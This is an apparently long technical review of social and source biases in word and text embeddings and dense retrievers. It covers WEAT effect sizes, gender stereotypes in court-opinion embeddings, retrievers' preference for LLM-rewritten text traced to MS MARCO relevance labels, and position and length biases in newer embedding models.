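The male names average 0.08 and the female names −0.06, a difference of 0.14. Dividing this by the standard deviation of the four values, about 0.073, gives a d of about 1.9, close to the maximum of 2 for sets of equal size.

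A permutation test then checks whether chance could explain the result. It reshuffles the names into two sets of equal size and counts how often a new split gives a larger difference than the real one. Four names allow only six splits, so even the most extreme result would come up by chance one time in six. The standard career and family test has eight names in each set, which allows 12,870 splits.

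A large effect size d can come from differences in similarity that are too small to change the order of any two documents in the search results. If every value of s in the example were ten times smaller, d would still be 1.9, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. The effect size also doesn't show whether the male names are close to career words, the female names are close to family words, or both. *ML-EAT* (Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe, 2024) addresses this second problem by reporting the association at three levels, down to each individual target set.

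Ono and colleagues ran the ten standard tests on seven models. In word2vec and GloVe, male names were associated with career words and female names with family words, with effect sizes of 1.89 and 1.72 respectively. But the tests rely on cosine similarity, which can mislead when vectors point in similar directions. In GPT-2, an early language model, randomly chosen pairs of vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.997. The researchers corrected for this by whitening the vectors, or rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction.

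After whitening, 12 of the 70 results lost significance and 10 gained it. Eight of the 12 came from tests of whether European-American names are closer to pleasant words than African-American names are. On one of these tests, GloVe's effect size dropped from 0.95 to 0.24, while its effect size on the career and family test barely changed, ending at 1.63.

Whitened scores are not necessarily more trustworthy than raw ones here. Whitening brought GPT-2's similarities much closer to human judgments of word similarity, but it made sentence similarity slightly worse for the two contrastively trained models, which are the most like a retriever. Search systems also normally rank with the raw vectors. A finding that appears in both raw and whitened scores is better supported, and in the older word embeddings the link between gender and career holds up under both measures better than the racial associations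 do.

### Whether embeddings only mirror society

A common objection is that none of this is bias, because most nurses are women and the vectors reflect training text that reflects this fact.

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this view in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017). They compared the Google News embedding with American employment data and found that women's share of an occupation accounted for 46% of the variation in how far the word for it leaned towards women. Words for occupations with about as many women as men had almost no lean. In embeddings trained separately on each decade of twentieth-century American text, words for occupations as a whole leaned towards men, but less and less between the 1950s and the 1990s, as women's share of those jobs grew. In *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender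 Gaps* (2019), Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues compared embeddings of tweets from 99 countries with official figures on gender gaps in education, politics, economics and health.

Garg and colleagues also supply some of the best evidence against the objection. When they put women's share of each occupation into the same statistical model as the crowd workers' stereotype ratings, the ratings still predicted the gender lean of the occupation words, but the employment shares were no longer significant predictors. The two predictors overlap, so employment may still have some influence of its own. But the vectors seem to track people's beliefs about jobs more closely than actual employment.

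Embeddings don't reflect all beliefs equally well. For *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, Joseph and Morgan (2020) surveyed 247 people about 57 kinds of person, from "judge" to "thug", and compared the answers and three older surveys with twelve public embeddings. The average correlation was only 0.32. Embeddings captured beliefs about gender much better than beliefs about race, and they were most accurate for extreme beliefs that many people share, including crude stereotypes. For example, the best embedding measure of how strongly people associate each label with being Black was accurate for "thug" and "criminal" but not for "liberal".

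Even an embedding that perfectly reflected past usage could be a poor guide to which people a search should return. Most electricians are men, which helps in guessing the sex of an unknown electrician but not in deciding whether a woman whose profile lists an electrician's license and ten years of experience is an electrician. Her profile already shows that she is. If her first name lowers her score, the system is using a statistic about electricians in general despite having much better evidence about her.

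Another problem with the objection is that results can reflect the text the model was trained on without reflecting the documents being searched. Even if half of the electricians in a directory were women, its rankings would still come from a model trained on text in which few electricians are. An appeal to realism doesn't justify this, because the relevant reality is the directory the user is searching.

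For other purposes, people want an embedding to reflect stereotypes. Garg and colleagues used embeddings to study stereotypes of the past, and an embedding without stereotypes would have been useless to them. Some gendered associations are also factual knowledge. The crowd workers in 2016 judged the pair "ovarian cancer" and "prostate cancer" appropriate, and a medical search engine that lost that distinction would be worse.

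### Embeddings trained on court opinions

Court opinions remain in use for a long time, so a model trained on them can pick up very old usage. Baker Gillis (2021) trained word2vec for *Sexism in the Judiciary* on 6.7 million American state court decisions spanning three centuries.

The result depended heavily on the choice of words. With employment terms from Caliskan and colleagues and gendered terms from Garg and colleagues, employment leaned towards men by only 0.03, well within the vocabulary's standard deviation of about 0.07. Using only some of the words reversed the direction. Baker Gillis then built new lists from the 500 words whose use differed most between sentences about women and those about men. With these lists, employment leaned towards men by 0.19 and family towards women by 0.22.

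The second result is partly built into the method, since words that courts use mostly about men will probably lean towards men. It does show how the words divide, with all the employment terms among the 500 on the male side and all the family terms on the female side. "Office" was the most male word apart from pronouns and legal terms, and "husband" was the most female word apart from pronouns.

Baker Gillis repeated the analysis for each five-year period of the past century. Employment terms were more closely associated with men in every period before 1980, and the association stayed near zero afterwards. The trend closely followed women's growing share of the workforce (an R² of 0.88), although two trends that both run steadily for a century will usually correlate. An embedding trained on the whole collection blends these periods, so a tool for searching current employment law could carry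 an association that recent opinions no longer support.

Other researchers have used embeddings to measure bias in judicial opinions. Ash, Chen and Ornaghi, whose work Baker Gillis describes, found less gender bias in opinions by women and by younger judges. In 2019 Rice, Rhodes and Nteta reported that in embeddings of American court opinions, African-American names were closer to unpleasant words than European-American names were. All of these studies examined word vectors, and none tested what a legal search engine returns.

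### Tests of current text embedding models

Results for word2vec may not carry over to today's embedding models, which read whole passages and have had contrastive training. *Bias in Text Embedding Models* (Rakivnenko, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) measured how close nine commercial and open models place the names of several dozen occupations to "woman" and "man", and to "girl" and "boy". Most models placed "nurse" closer to the female words and jobs such as "captain" or "manager" closer to the male ones.

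Beyond that, the models disagreed. Llama 2, a general language model, leaned female for every occupation, including construction worker. The Chinese version of a model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence put "sheriff" among its most female occupations, but the test words were English. The results also depended on the choice of word pair. In Cohere's model, "lawyer" and "accountant" were closer to "man" than to "woman", but closer to "girl" than to "boy".

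*Word Embedding Bias in Large Language Models* (Chuthamsatid, Potka and Thomo, 2025) ran a similar test on five models. It recorded whether each of up to 100,000 common English words was closer to a list of female terms such as "she" and "daughter" or to a matching male list.

| Model | Closer to female terms, 100 most common words | Closer to female terms, 100,000 most common words |
|---|---|---|
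| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 62% | 63% |
| Cohere embed-english-v3.0 | 21% | 33% |
| Google text-embedding-004 | 31% | 29% |
| BGE-M3 | 14% | 46% |
| Microsoft E5-large-v2 | 17% | 14% |

When 86% of a vocabulary leans one way, the cause is more likely to be where the gender terms sit in the space than a stereotype about each word, so it would be a mistake to read this table as a ranking of sexism. The relative positions of "nurse" and "engineer" are better evidence of stereotypes than the overall lean. The study's racial comparisons are harder still to interpret, because the word lists, which ChatGPT generated, mix race with nationality. The White list includes "Canadian" and "Italian", and the Black list includes "Kenyan" and "Haitian".

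*On Debiasing Text Embeddings Through Context Injection* (2024) reports that higher-performing embedding models were more prone to capturing biases, though they were also better at incorporating context that a user adds. *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026) found large bias effects of nearly the same size for a multilingual model, with d at 0.94 in English and 0.93 in Hindi.

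Several recent studies look at recruitment, where embeddings often match people with jobs. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, applied WEAT to 40 synthetic job postings and two embedding models, one from the Gemma family and one from the Qwen3 family. Half of the postings used words like "competitive" and "decisive", and the other half used words like "collaborative" and "supportive". The first group was closer to male terms than the second, with effect sizes from 1.01 to 1.45. But the two groups also advertised different kinds of job, such as sales strategist and patient care coordinator, so the test can't separate the effect of wording from that of occupation.

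Training a model for recruitment may strengthen such associations. *Unified Work Embeddings* (2025) describes a model built from MPNet and trained further on jobs and skills. On a test measuring how strongly men are associated with engineering job titles and women with artistic ones, the effect size rose from 1.16 to 1.57. On the standard career and family test, it hardly changed, from 0.388 to 0.392. The new model also computes similarity differently from MPNet, but a variant with ordinary sentence embeddings still scored 1.51 on the engineering test, so the similarity formula doesn't account for most of the rise. The paper states that its tests don't measure the effect on hiring or matching, which would require testing the rankings themselves.

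In *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, Yadav (2026) used text closer to real documents, 99,000 biographies of people in 28 professions. For each profession, Yadav averaged the similarity between men's and women's biographies and treated a lower average as a sign of more bias. Two models trained to copy another model's outputs (distillation) averaged about 0.59, compared with 0.78 for the base E5 model. Two models trained to classify pairs of texts as relevant or irrelevant were much closer to the base, at 0.76 and 0.72.

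The study also shows how the choice of measurement affects the result. An initial analysis treated every pair of biographies as a separate observation, up to 290 million for one profession, and gave a p-value of about zero for a difference of only 0.0046. Each biography appears in thousands of pairs, so the pairs aren't independent, and Yadav switched to comparing the 28 professions instead. The distilled models' lower scores passed this stricter test. But when Yadav subtracted the average vector from every embedding, the difference became unstable and sometimes reversed. A second benchmark, which compares stereotyped with anti-stereotyped phrases, suggested more bias in only some categories. The biography score also lacks a baseline. A model that spreads all biographies further apart will score lower even if gender has no effect on its embeddings, so the similarity between men's and women's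 biographies should be compared with the similarity within each group.

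## How relevance labels teach a retriever what to prefer

Comparing word vectors can reveal an association, but it rarely shows which part of training produced the association or whether it changes a ranking. Source bias, a retriever's preference for machine-written text over human-written text with the same meaning, gives better evidence on both points. Researchers can have a language model rewrite any document, put both versions in one corpus, and see which ranks higher. They can also repeat the test on the same retriever at different stages of its training.

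### The first measurements

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) coined the term "source bias" in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*. They had the language model Llama 2 rewrite every document in SciFact, a collection of 5,183 scientific abstracts, and NQ320K, which holds 109,739 Wikipedia documents along with questions that people typed into Google. Each rewrite kept the relevance labels of its original. The researchers and their colleagues compared 50 pairs from each collection without knowing which version Llama 2 had written. By majority vote, the two versions were equally relevant to the query in all the SciFact pairs and 98% of the NQ320K pairs.

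To measure the preference, they scored each ranked list twice with nDCG, once counting only human-written documents as relevant and once counting only machine-written ones. Relative Δ compares the two scores:

$$\text{Relative }\Delta = \frac{N_{\text{human}} - N_{\text{machine}}}{\frac{1}{2}\,(N_{\text{human}} + N_{\text{machine}})} \times 100\%$$

If the human-written versions score 24.0 and the machine-written ones 31.0, the difference is −7.0, the average is 27.5 and Relative Δ is −25.5%. A negative value means the machine rewrites rank higher.

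At the top position (nDCG@1), all four dense retrievers favored the rewrites, with values from −25.5 to −47.0 on SciFact and from −7.1 to −51.8 on NQ320K. BM25 leaned towards the originals, with +23.9 on SciFact and +16.5 on NQ320K. When ChatGPT did the rewriting, BM25's preference on SciFact disappeared, but the dense retrievers still favored the rewrites. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) also describes the preferences of keyword methods as varying. When the reranker monoT5 reordered BM25's top 100 SciFact results, the preference switched to the rewrites, going from +23.9 to −67.3.

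Dai and colleagues suspected that the bias came from similarities between retrievers and language models. Both are transformers with similar pretraining, which might make machine-written text easier for a retriever to match. If so, almost any modern dense retriever would have the bias. But the developers of the four retrievers had also trained all of them on MS MARCO, the collection of Bing questions.

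### The same models before and after MS MARCO

To separate these explanations, Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, tested four retrievers on the same two collections before and after training on MS MARCO. The earlier versions had been trained contrastively on pairs that a program built from raw text, without any human relevance labels. The table gives Relative Δ at the top position.

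| Model | SciFact, before | SciFact, after | NQ320K, before | NQ320K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | +19.9 | −25.5 | +17.7 | −22.6 |
| E5 | −117.2 | −37.7 | +51.0 | −17.2 |
| AugTriever Hybrid TQGen+ | −11.3 | −75.9 | −95.6 | +7.4 |
| AugTriever Hybrid All | +8.4 | −71.4 | −91.3 | −5.3 |

After training on MS MARCO, Contriever went from favoring human text to favoring machine text on both SciFact and NQ320K. Before the training, it ranked a relevant human-written abstract first for about 83 of SciFact's 300 test queries and a relevant machine rewrite first for about 68. Afterwards, the counts were 72 and 93. The shift was nearly the same on NQ320K, which has 7,830 test queries, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

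Xion and Nejdl conclude that MS MARCO consistently shifts rankings towards machine-written text, but the results for the other models are less consistent. Seven of the eight results after training are negative, but three of the eight had leaned further towards machine text before training. The models they trained themselves also mostly became much worse at retrieval. AugTriever's −75.9 is based on only 29 SciFact queries where the top result was a right answer (9 human-written answers and 20 machine-written), down from about 138 before training. Contriever provides the clearest evidence because its MS MARCO version is a standard public release that works well.

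Training on the human-written NQ320K documents left all four models favoring human text, with scores from +32.6 to +96.4, while training on SciFact gave mixed results. When Xion and Nejdl replaced the NQ320K documents with their rewrites but kept the architecture and questions the same, Contriever's preference reversed, from +96.4 to −49.7. The test searched the same collection that the training passages came from, so the model may partly have learned their exact wording rather than a general style.

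### Thirteen retrievers on fourteen datasets

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Data, Not Model*, ran a broader comparison. They tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets from Cocktail, a benchmark that pairs human-written passages with machine-written versions. They also used a different measure, because Relative Δ mixes a preference for one source with how well the retriever works, as the AugTriever result shows. Their measure, ΔNDSR, ignores relevance and looks only at who wrote the top k results:

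$$\Delta\text{NDSR}@k = \frac{h_1 w_1 + h_2 w_2 + \dots + h_k w_k}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_k}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here h_i is 1 if a person wrote the document at rank i and −1 if a machine did, and the weight w_i is larger for higher ranks. The result is the human-written documents' share of the total weight minus the machine-written documents' share, so it ranges from −1 to 1. A value of −0.10 means that machine-written documents have 55% of the weight and human-written documents have 45%.

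| Type of retriever | Models | Results that favor machine text |
|---|---|---|
| Trained mainly on relevance labels such as MS MARCO's | 5 | 69 of 70 |
| General-purpose embedding models | 5 | 29 of 70 |
| Trained without relevance labels | 3 | 16 of 42 |

Huang and colleagues describe the preferences of general-purpose models, the kind many RAG systems use, as inconsistent. This is true of the group, but some of the models are quite consistent individually. GTE favored machine text on 13 of the 14 datasets. BCE favored human text on 12, by as much as 0.642 on a dataset of climate claims, which is larger than any preference for machine text in the comparison. Averaging the preferences of such models would make them look neutral, although few of them are.

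The groups also overlap in their training. According to Xion and Nejdl, the finished version of E5 was trained on MS MARCO too, among other datasets. They found that it favored machine text on both of their collections (−22.7 and −29.4), whereas Huang and colleagues found almost no preference on SciFact (+0.004) and a preference for human text on questions from Google (+0.153). The studies used different measures and corpora, so both results could be right, but whether E5 appears biased depends on the test.

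Huang and colleagues then trained the three label-free models on MS MARCO. Of the 42 results, 34 moved towards favouring machine text, and 38 favoured it in the end. This is stronger evidence than Xion and Nejdl's, because these models still retrieved well after training.

Length was a possible confounder, since most of Cocktail's rewrites are shorter than the originals and retrievers often favor short passages. The researchers had another language model write versions longer than the originals. The preference for machine text weakened, often greatly, but the five label-trained retrievers still showed it in 64 of 70 results.

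### How a surface feature gets into the score

MS MARCO predates the language models that wrote the rewrites, and neither its editors nor Contriever's developers set out to favor machine-written text. Huang and colleagues explain the preference by extending van den Oord and colleagues' result about the best possible contrastive score.

Suppose training shows the model a query q and several documents, of which one is the positive. The positive comes from a distribution p_pos(d | q), and each negative comes from p_neg(d | q). Let P_i be the true probability that document i is the positive, given the query and all the documents, and let π_i be the probability that the model assigns to it. The expected loss is then

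$$-\sum_i P_i \log \pi_i = H(P) + \text{KL}(P\,\|\,\pi)$$

H(P) is the entropy of P, which the model can't change. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π is from P. It is never negative and equals zero only when the two match, so the best possible model reproduces P.

Bayes' rule then says what P is. If document i is the positive, it came from p_pos and all the others came from p_neg. Dividing by the probability that every document came from p_neg, which is the same for each i, leaves

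$$P_i \propto \frac{p_{\text{pos}}(d_i \mid q)}{p_{\text{neg}}(d_i \mid q)}$$

Since the model computes π by exponentiating its scores and normalizing them, the best score is the logarithm of this ratio plus a constant C(q). The constant is the same for every document, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

Now describe each document by its meaning M and its surface features A, such as fluency. The probability of both together is the probability of M times the probability of A given M, so the logarithm splits in two:

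$$s^*(q,d) = \log\frac{p_{\text{pos}}(M \mid q)}{p_{\text{neg}}(M \mid q)} + \log\frac{p_{\text{pos}}(A \mid q, M)}{p_{\text{neg}}(A \mid q, M)} + C(q)$$

A searcher who cares only about content wants the part of the score that depends on meaning alone. The part that depends on surface features, A, vanishes only if positives and negatives with the same meaning also have the same mix of those features. Any feature that separates them enters the score, even if it has nothing to do with answering the query.

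For example, suppose that among passages with the same meaning, 60% of positives are polished, but only 40% of negatives are. A polished passage's score rises by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and a rough passage's score falls by the same amount, so the gap is 0.81. The score in this formula is cosine similarity divided by the temperature τ, so with τ = 0.05, the gap in cosine similarity is 0.81 × 0.05, or about 0.04. That could easily reorder passages whose scores are otherwise close.

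Real positives do look more polished. Huang and colleagues compared the MS MARCO passages that editors had marked as relevant to some training query with the rest of the collection. The marked passages had lower perplexity, meaning they were more predictable to a language model, by 0.21 standard deviations. They also used slightly rarer words, by 0.05 standard deviations. Machine-written versions differed from their originals in the same directions, by 0.27 and 0.15. The researchers suggest that positives often come from the main text of edited pages, while the rest of the collection includes forum posts and boilerplate.

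These differences are small and don't quite match what the derivation requires. The derivation concerns positives and negatives with the same meaning, whereas the measurements compare whole pools of passages, which may cover different subjects. The derivation shows how labels could create source bias, but only an experiment can confirm that they do.

Subtracting the vector of an original passage from that of its rewrite gives the direction in which rewriting moves it. Huang and colleagues found that the average direction was similar across most datasets and tended to match the direction from negatives to positives in MS MARCO. Individual passages can differ from this average. One moved somewhat against it, with a cosine of −0.22, and the typical passage in the same collection had a cosine of only 0.15 with it.

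### Changing the negatives

If the mismatch between positives and negatives causes the bias, a smaller mismatch should produce less bias. Huang and colleagues tested this by training a BERT retriever on MS MARCO several times, changing only the negatives each time. The table shows averages over the 14 datasets.

| Negatives for each query | ΔNDSR@5 | nDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Other queries' positives | −0.023 | 0.475 |
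| Other queries' positives plus one hard negative from the wider corpus | −0.097 | 0.493 |
| Only the hard negative from the wider corpus | −0.109 | 0.487 |
| A hard negative chosen from other queries' positives | −0.023 | 0.478 |

The bias was close to zero, at roughly 51% machine text to 49% human, when every negative was also a positive for another query, which made positives and negatives about equally polished. Adding one passage from the wider corpus to the negatives increased the bias fourfold. Removing the other queries' positives as well added very little, and this further increase remained small when the researchers repeated the training with other random seeds.

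Hard negatives are more difficult as well as less polished, so their difficulty might have caused the bias. The last row of the table shows a test of this, in which BM25 still picked passages that closely matched the query, but only from other queries' positives. The bias stayed at −0.023, so it seems to depend on where the negatives come from.

Using only other queries' positives lowered average nDCG@5 by 0.018, or about 4%, compared with the standard mixture. On two sets of web queries with unusually thorough labels, the score fell from 0.706 to 0.640 and from 0.701 to 0.642, while on four other datasets it rose slightly. The bias didn't disappear on every dataset, and was still −0.182 on a collection of COVID-19 research.

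Training on datasets other than MS MARCO can also produce a preference for machine text. A public version of Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever, trained only on Google questions and Wikipedia passages, favored machine text on all 14 datasets, with an average of −0.263. This is hard to reconcile with Xion and Nejdl, who trained on similar questions and found a preference for human text. One possible reason is that Karpukhin and colleagues added a hard negative from the wider corpus for each question, while Xion and Nejdl mention none. Another is that Xion and Nejdl's models had been trained on passages from the same collection they searched. Neither study tests these possibilities.

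Huang and colleagues are more careful in their text than in their title. They note that changing the negatives also changes their topics and how many of them are correct answers that weren't labelled as such. They call relevance labels "a plausible contributor to source bias, rather than its sole cause". Together with Contriever's reversal, the experiment supports a slightly stronger claim, because changing the training data alone was enough to create most of the preference or remove it.

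### Removing the direction from finished embeddings

The second intervention needs no retraining. If n is the average direction from originals to rewrites, scaled to length 1, then each document vector v becomes

$$v' = v - \langle v, n \rangle\, n$$

The angle brackets stand for the dot product, so the formula removes the part of the vector that lies along n. Huang and colleagues estimated n for each dataset from 1,100 pairs of passages in the other datasets, so the correction wasn't fitted to the data used to test it.

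The correction weakened the preference in all five label-trained retrievers, but by very different amounts. On average, 13% of the bias remained in ANCE and 68% in DRAGON. For ANCE on SciFact, the correction overshot, changing the bias from −0.025 to +0.095. It also reduced the bias in 23 of 25 cases on text by a newer language model, Qwen3-32B.

Huang and colleagues report how the choice of negatives affects retrieval quality, but they give no figures for the projection's effect on it. The projection could make the retriever somewhat worse at finding answers, because the direction it removes overlaps with the one that separates positives from negatives.

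### The dispute over perplexity

A rival explanation is that retrievers score text higher because its perplexity is low. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability that a language model gives to a text's tokens. If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Language models tend to choose likely words, so their text usually has lower perplexity than human text.

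Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed case for this view in *Perplexity Trap*. They had Llama 2 rewrite the same documents with varying randomness in its word choice. The less random versions had lower perplexity and received higher scores from the retriever ANCE. The correlation between perplexity and score was stronger than −0.8 on each of three datasets. These correlations compare averages for whole sets of rewrites, so they are weak evidence about individual documents.

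Wang and colleagues also used a two-stage regression to estimate the causal effect of perplexity on a retriever's scores. The first stage predicts each document's perplexity only from whether a human or a machine wrote it, and the second relates the retriever's score to that prediction. Of 18 estimates, covering six retrievers on three datasets, ten were statistically significant, and all ten linked lower perplexity to higher scores.

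This method works only if the source affects the score through perplexity and in no other way. With a single two-valued predictor, the estimate reduces to a simple fraction:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{\text{mean score of rewrites} - \text{mean score of originals}}{\text{mean perplexity of rewrites} - \text{mean perplexity of originals}}$$

The numerator is just source bias, measured in scores. If a retriever ignored perplexity and rewarded only rare words, the estimate would still be negative, because rewrites tend to have both rarer words and lower perplexity. The regression therefore can't separate the effect of perplexity from the effects of other features that change when a language model rewrites a text.

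*Perplexity Trap* proves, under strong assumptions, that learning to predict missing words and learning to retrieve push a document's vectors in related directions. If those assumptions hold, a retriever would favor predictable text as a by-product of its pretraining. For example, the averaged vectors of a query and a relevant document must point in exactly the same direction, and further training must not disturb the link between the model's vectors and its word predictions. The proof doesn't depend on human labels, so it doesn't explain why Contriever favors human text before training on MS MARCO and machine text afterwards.

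Xion and Nejdl tested on individual pairs whether perplexity drives the ranking. They attached BERT's word-predicting layer to each retriever, used it to compute the perplexity of both versions of a passage, and counted how often the version with lower perplexity also got the higher relevance score. If perplexity drove the ranking, this should happen well over half the time. For Contriever on SciFact, it happened 42.2% of the time before training on MS MARCO and 46.1% afterwards, and the other results were also near or below 50%. This counts against a simple version of the hypothesis, but the perplexities may not be accurate, because the word-predicting layer fits BERT's original vectors and training a retriever changes them.

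When Huang and colleagues measured perplexity with a separate language model, Llama 3, they did find that all five label-trained retrievers gave somewhat higher scores to documents with lower perplexity, across about 57.6 million query-document pairs. The retrievers also gave somewhat higher scores to documents with rarer words. Huang and colleagues also tried Wang and colleagues' correction, which subtracts an estimated effect of perplexity from each score. In 25 comparisons, 64.5% of the bias remained after this correction, compared with 51.2% after the projection.

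Most likely, low perplexity is one of several signs of polished text, and the training data determine whether a retriever ranks such text higher. Perplexity may still have some effect of its own, but it is a poor main explanation because the preference changes with the labels while the rewrites' perplexity stays the same.

### Other assumptions in the labels

The derivation applies beyond fluency and machine-written text to anything that makes a passage more likely to receive a label, including how the dataset's creators collected their queries and candidates.

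MS MARCO's questions average about six words, while the claims in the climate dataset average about twenty. A retriever trained on MS MARCO learns what counts as a match from Bing users' short web searches, and the labels don't show what a lawyer or a doctor would accept as an answer. The editors could not label a good passage as relevant to a question if Bing ranked it too low for them to see, so the labels may also reflect some of Bing's ranking preferences.

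Relevance labels are also incomplete. In Cocktail's version of MS MARCO, the average query has 1.1 passages labeled relevant. Two smaller test sets use the same 542,203 passages, but their assessors judged many more passages per query and labeled an average of 95.4 and 66.8 as relevant. The queries differ, and the assessors may have been more generous, but a gap this large suggests that most of the relevant passages in MS MARCO have no label.

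This matters for training because a hard negative may well be one of these unlabelled answers. The positive and negative then have nearly the same meaning and differ mainly in whatever led Bing and the editor to choose one over the other. These are the pairs for which surface features can affect the score in the derivation. Filtering hard negatives by score should make such pairs less common.

A retriever also learns from relevance labels to treat some documents as more relevant than others, regardless of the query. *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?* (2026) calls this tendency a relevance prior. It can be useful. Earlier studies cited in the paper trained classifiers to recognize low-quality passages without seeing a query, and deleting those passages saved storage with little loss in search quality. But the paper also finds that documents with a low prior are harder to find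 even when they are relevant. The benefit may outweigh this drawback on the open web, where many pages are junk, but less so for a tenant whose only useful answer is in a badly written forum post.

Language models now do much of the labeling and could add their own preferences. Wang and colleagues cite several studies in which language models acting as judges overrated machine-written text. If a model with that tendency decides which passages count as positives, it will label too many machine-written passages as relevant, and a retriever trained on those labels will learn to favor them. The reversal in Contriever after training on rewritten passages shows how strongly training text can matter, but that experiment changed the passages rather than the judge. A language model that only writes queries for human-written documents might have less effect on this preference, since the documents stay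 human-written.

All 13 retrievers in Huang and colleagues' comparison date from 2023 or earlier. Newer models such as Qwen3 Embedding and Gemini Embedding learned from far more machine-generated data, and the 2026 studies didn't test them. The newer models' source bias could be stronger or weaker than that of the older ones, or reversed, as BCE's is.

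## Effects of position, length, style, source and language on ranking

Training can make a retriever's scores depend on a document's fluency, length, style and language, and on how far down the answer appears.

A confounder is a feature that affects similarity scores even though the searcher cares only about content. A lawyer who needs the rules on rental deposits in Ohio wants documents from Ohio, so jurisdiction should count, but she rarely wants documents in only one style. If a memo's formal style makes it outrank a plain leaflet that states the same rule, style is a confounder in her search. Language should count for a client who reads only Italian, but it can be a confounder for a Swiss lawyer who reads German, French and Italian.

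Confounders are often correlated with features that should affect ranking. Ohio's courts probably share vocabulary and citation habits that distinguish their documents from other states', so a retriever may identify Ohio documents partly by their style. Removing style from the embeddings could then make it harder to find documents from the right jurisdiction.

### Preferences for early, short, repetitive and literal text

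Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, tested several possible confounders one at a time. They started from Wikipedia articles in which annotators had marked individual facts, such as where Albert Einstein studied, and turned each fact into a question. For each test they built 250 pairs of documents, one pair per question, and compared the scores that a retriever gave to the two documents in a pair. Four of the tests used pairs in which both documents contain the answer:

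- Position: the sentence with the answer comes first in one document and later in the other.
- Length: one document is the answer sentence alone, and the other adds the rest of the article.
- Repetition: two more sentences follow the answer, and they name the subject again in only one of the documents.
- Literal match: one document uses the same form of a name as the question, such as "NYC", and the other uses a different form, such as "New York City".

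The tests covered six dense retrievers, all from 2023 or earlier: two versions of Contriever, two of Dragon, RetroMAE and COCO-DR. They generally gave higher scores to versions of a text that were short or repetitive, matched the query's exact wording, or put the relevant information early.

The results are t-statistics, which divide the average gap in score by its standard error. They indicate that a gap is unlikely to be chance, but they don't directly measure its size. Dividing t by the square root of 250, the number of pairs, partly fixes this by giving the average gap in standard deviations. In the literal match test, when the question used the short form of a name, Dragon+, one of the two Dragon models, had a t of 16.62, or about 1.05 standard deviations. If the gaps follow a bell curve, Dragon+ scored the exact match higher in more than four pairs out of five.

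I would not count all of these preferences as faults.

Someone who asks for the sister city of an Italian town is arguably better served by one sentence than by a whole article. BM25 also rewards repeated words and lowers the scores of long documents. Length and repetition harm ranking when they count for more than whether a document contains the answer.

Fayyaz and colleagues tested several of these effects together by comparing pairs of documents. One document in each pair gave the subject's name twice, followed by a sentence about the subject that didn't answer the question. The other contained the answer, with the same four unrelated sentences from another article before and after it. The six retrievers scored the document with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 2.4% of pairs. The figure was 7.6% for the multi-vector model ColBERTv2 and 8.0% for ReasonIR-8B, a newer and much larger model.

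These figures describe a worst case that the researchers constructed. On ordinary questions from Google, the five retrievers with MS MARCO training had a recall@10 between 0.68 and 0.75, searching about 2.7 million passages. In the constructed test, the document with the answer is also mostly about something else, and a single vector has to represent all of it. Suppose a document's embedding were the average of its sentences' vectors, all of length 1. Suppose the answer sentence matched the question perfectly, and the four unrelated sentences, each appearing twice, were at right angles to it and to each other. The document's cosine similarity with the question would be 1/√17, or about 0.24. A short text on the right subject could easily score higher without answering the question.

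### Position in longer documents and newer models

In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) found that sentences near the start of a document contributed more to its vector, even when the sentences were in random order. They shuffled each document's sentences before embedding it because writers often put the main point first, so a model that gives more weight to opening sentences might only be reflecting how the text was written. They then estimated how much each sentence contributed to the vector. The effect was weak, with correlations between position and contribution from −0.08 to −0.13, so position explained less than 2% of the variation.

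They also inserted meaningless filler text into documents and measured how far the embedding moved. Filler at the start reduced similarity to the original embedding by up to 12.3% more than filler at the end. The difference varied with how a model encodes token order. In models with rotary encoding, similarity fell to 0.819 when the filler came first and 0.968 when it came last. In models with ALiBi encoding, it fell to 0.981 and 0.999.

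Neither test involves a query, so neither shows whether rankings change. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position-Aware Heterogeneous Information Retrieval Benchmark*, tested whether they do on ten newer embedding models. A language model wrote questions about particular parts of documents from 31 subject areas, in English and Chinese, and another translated the English data into eight more languages. Answers that appear late are more common in long documents, which are harder to embed wherever the answer appears, so the researchers compared positions only among documents of similar length.

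They divided each group of documents into 20 bins by how far down the answer appears and calculated a position sensitivity index:

$$\text{PSI} = 1 - \frac{\text{lowest nDCG@10 in any bin}}{\text{highest nDCG@10 in any bin}}$$

If a retriever scores 0.60 in its best bin and 0.45 in its worst, its PSI is 0.25. Random variation among the 20 bins also raises the index, so values near 0.1 may be mostly noise.

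| Model | PSI, up to 512 tokens | PSI, 1,537 to 2,048 tokens | nDCG@10 on the longer documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| gte-multilingual-base | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.320 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.433 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.539 |
| KaLM-Embedding-12B | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.277 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.163 |
| llama-embed-nemotron-8b | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.523 |
| inf-retriever-v1 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.547 |

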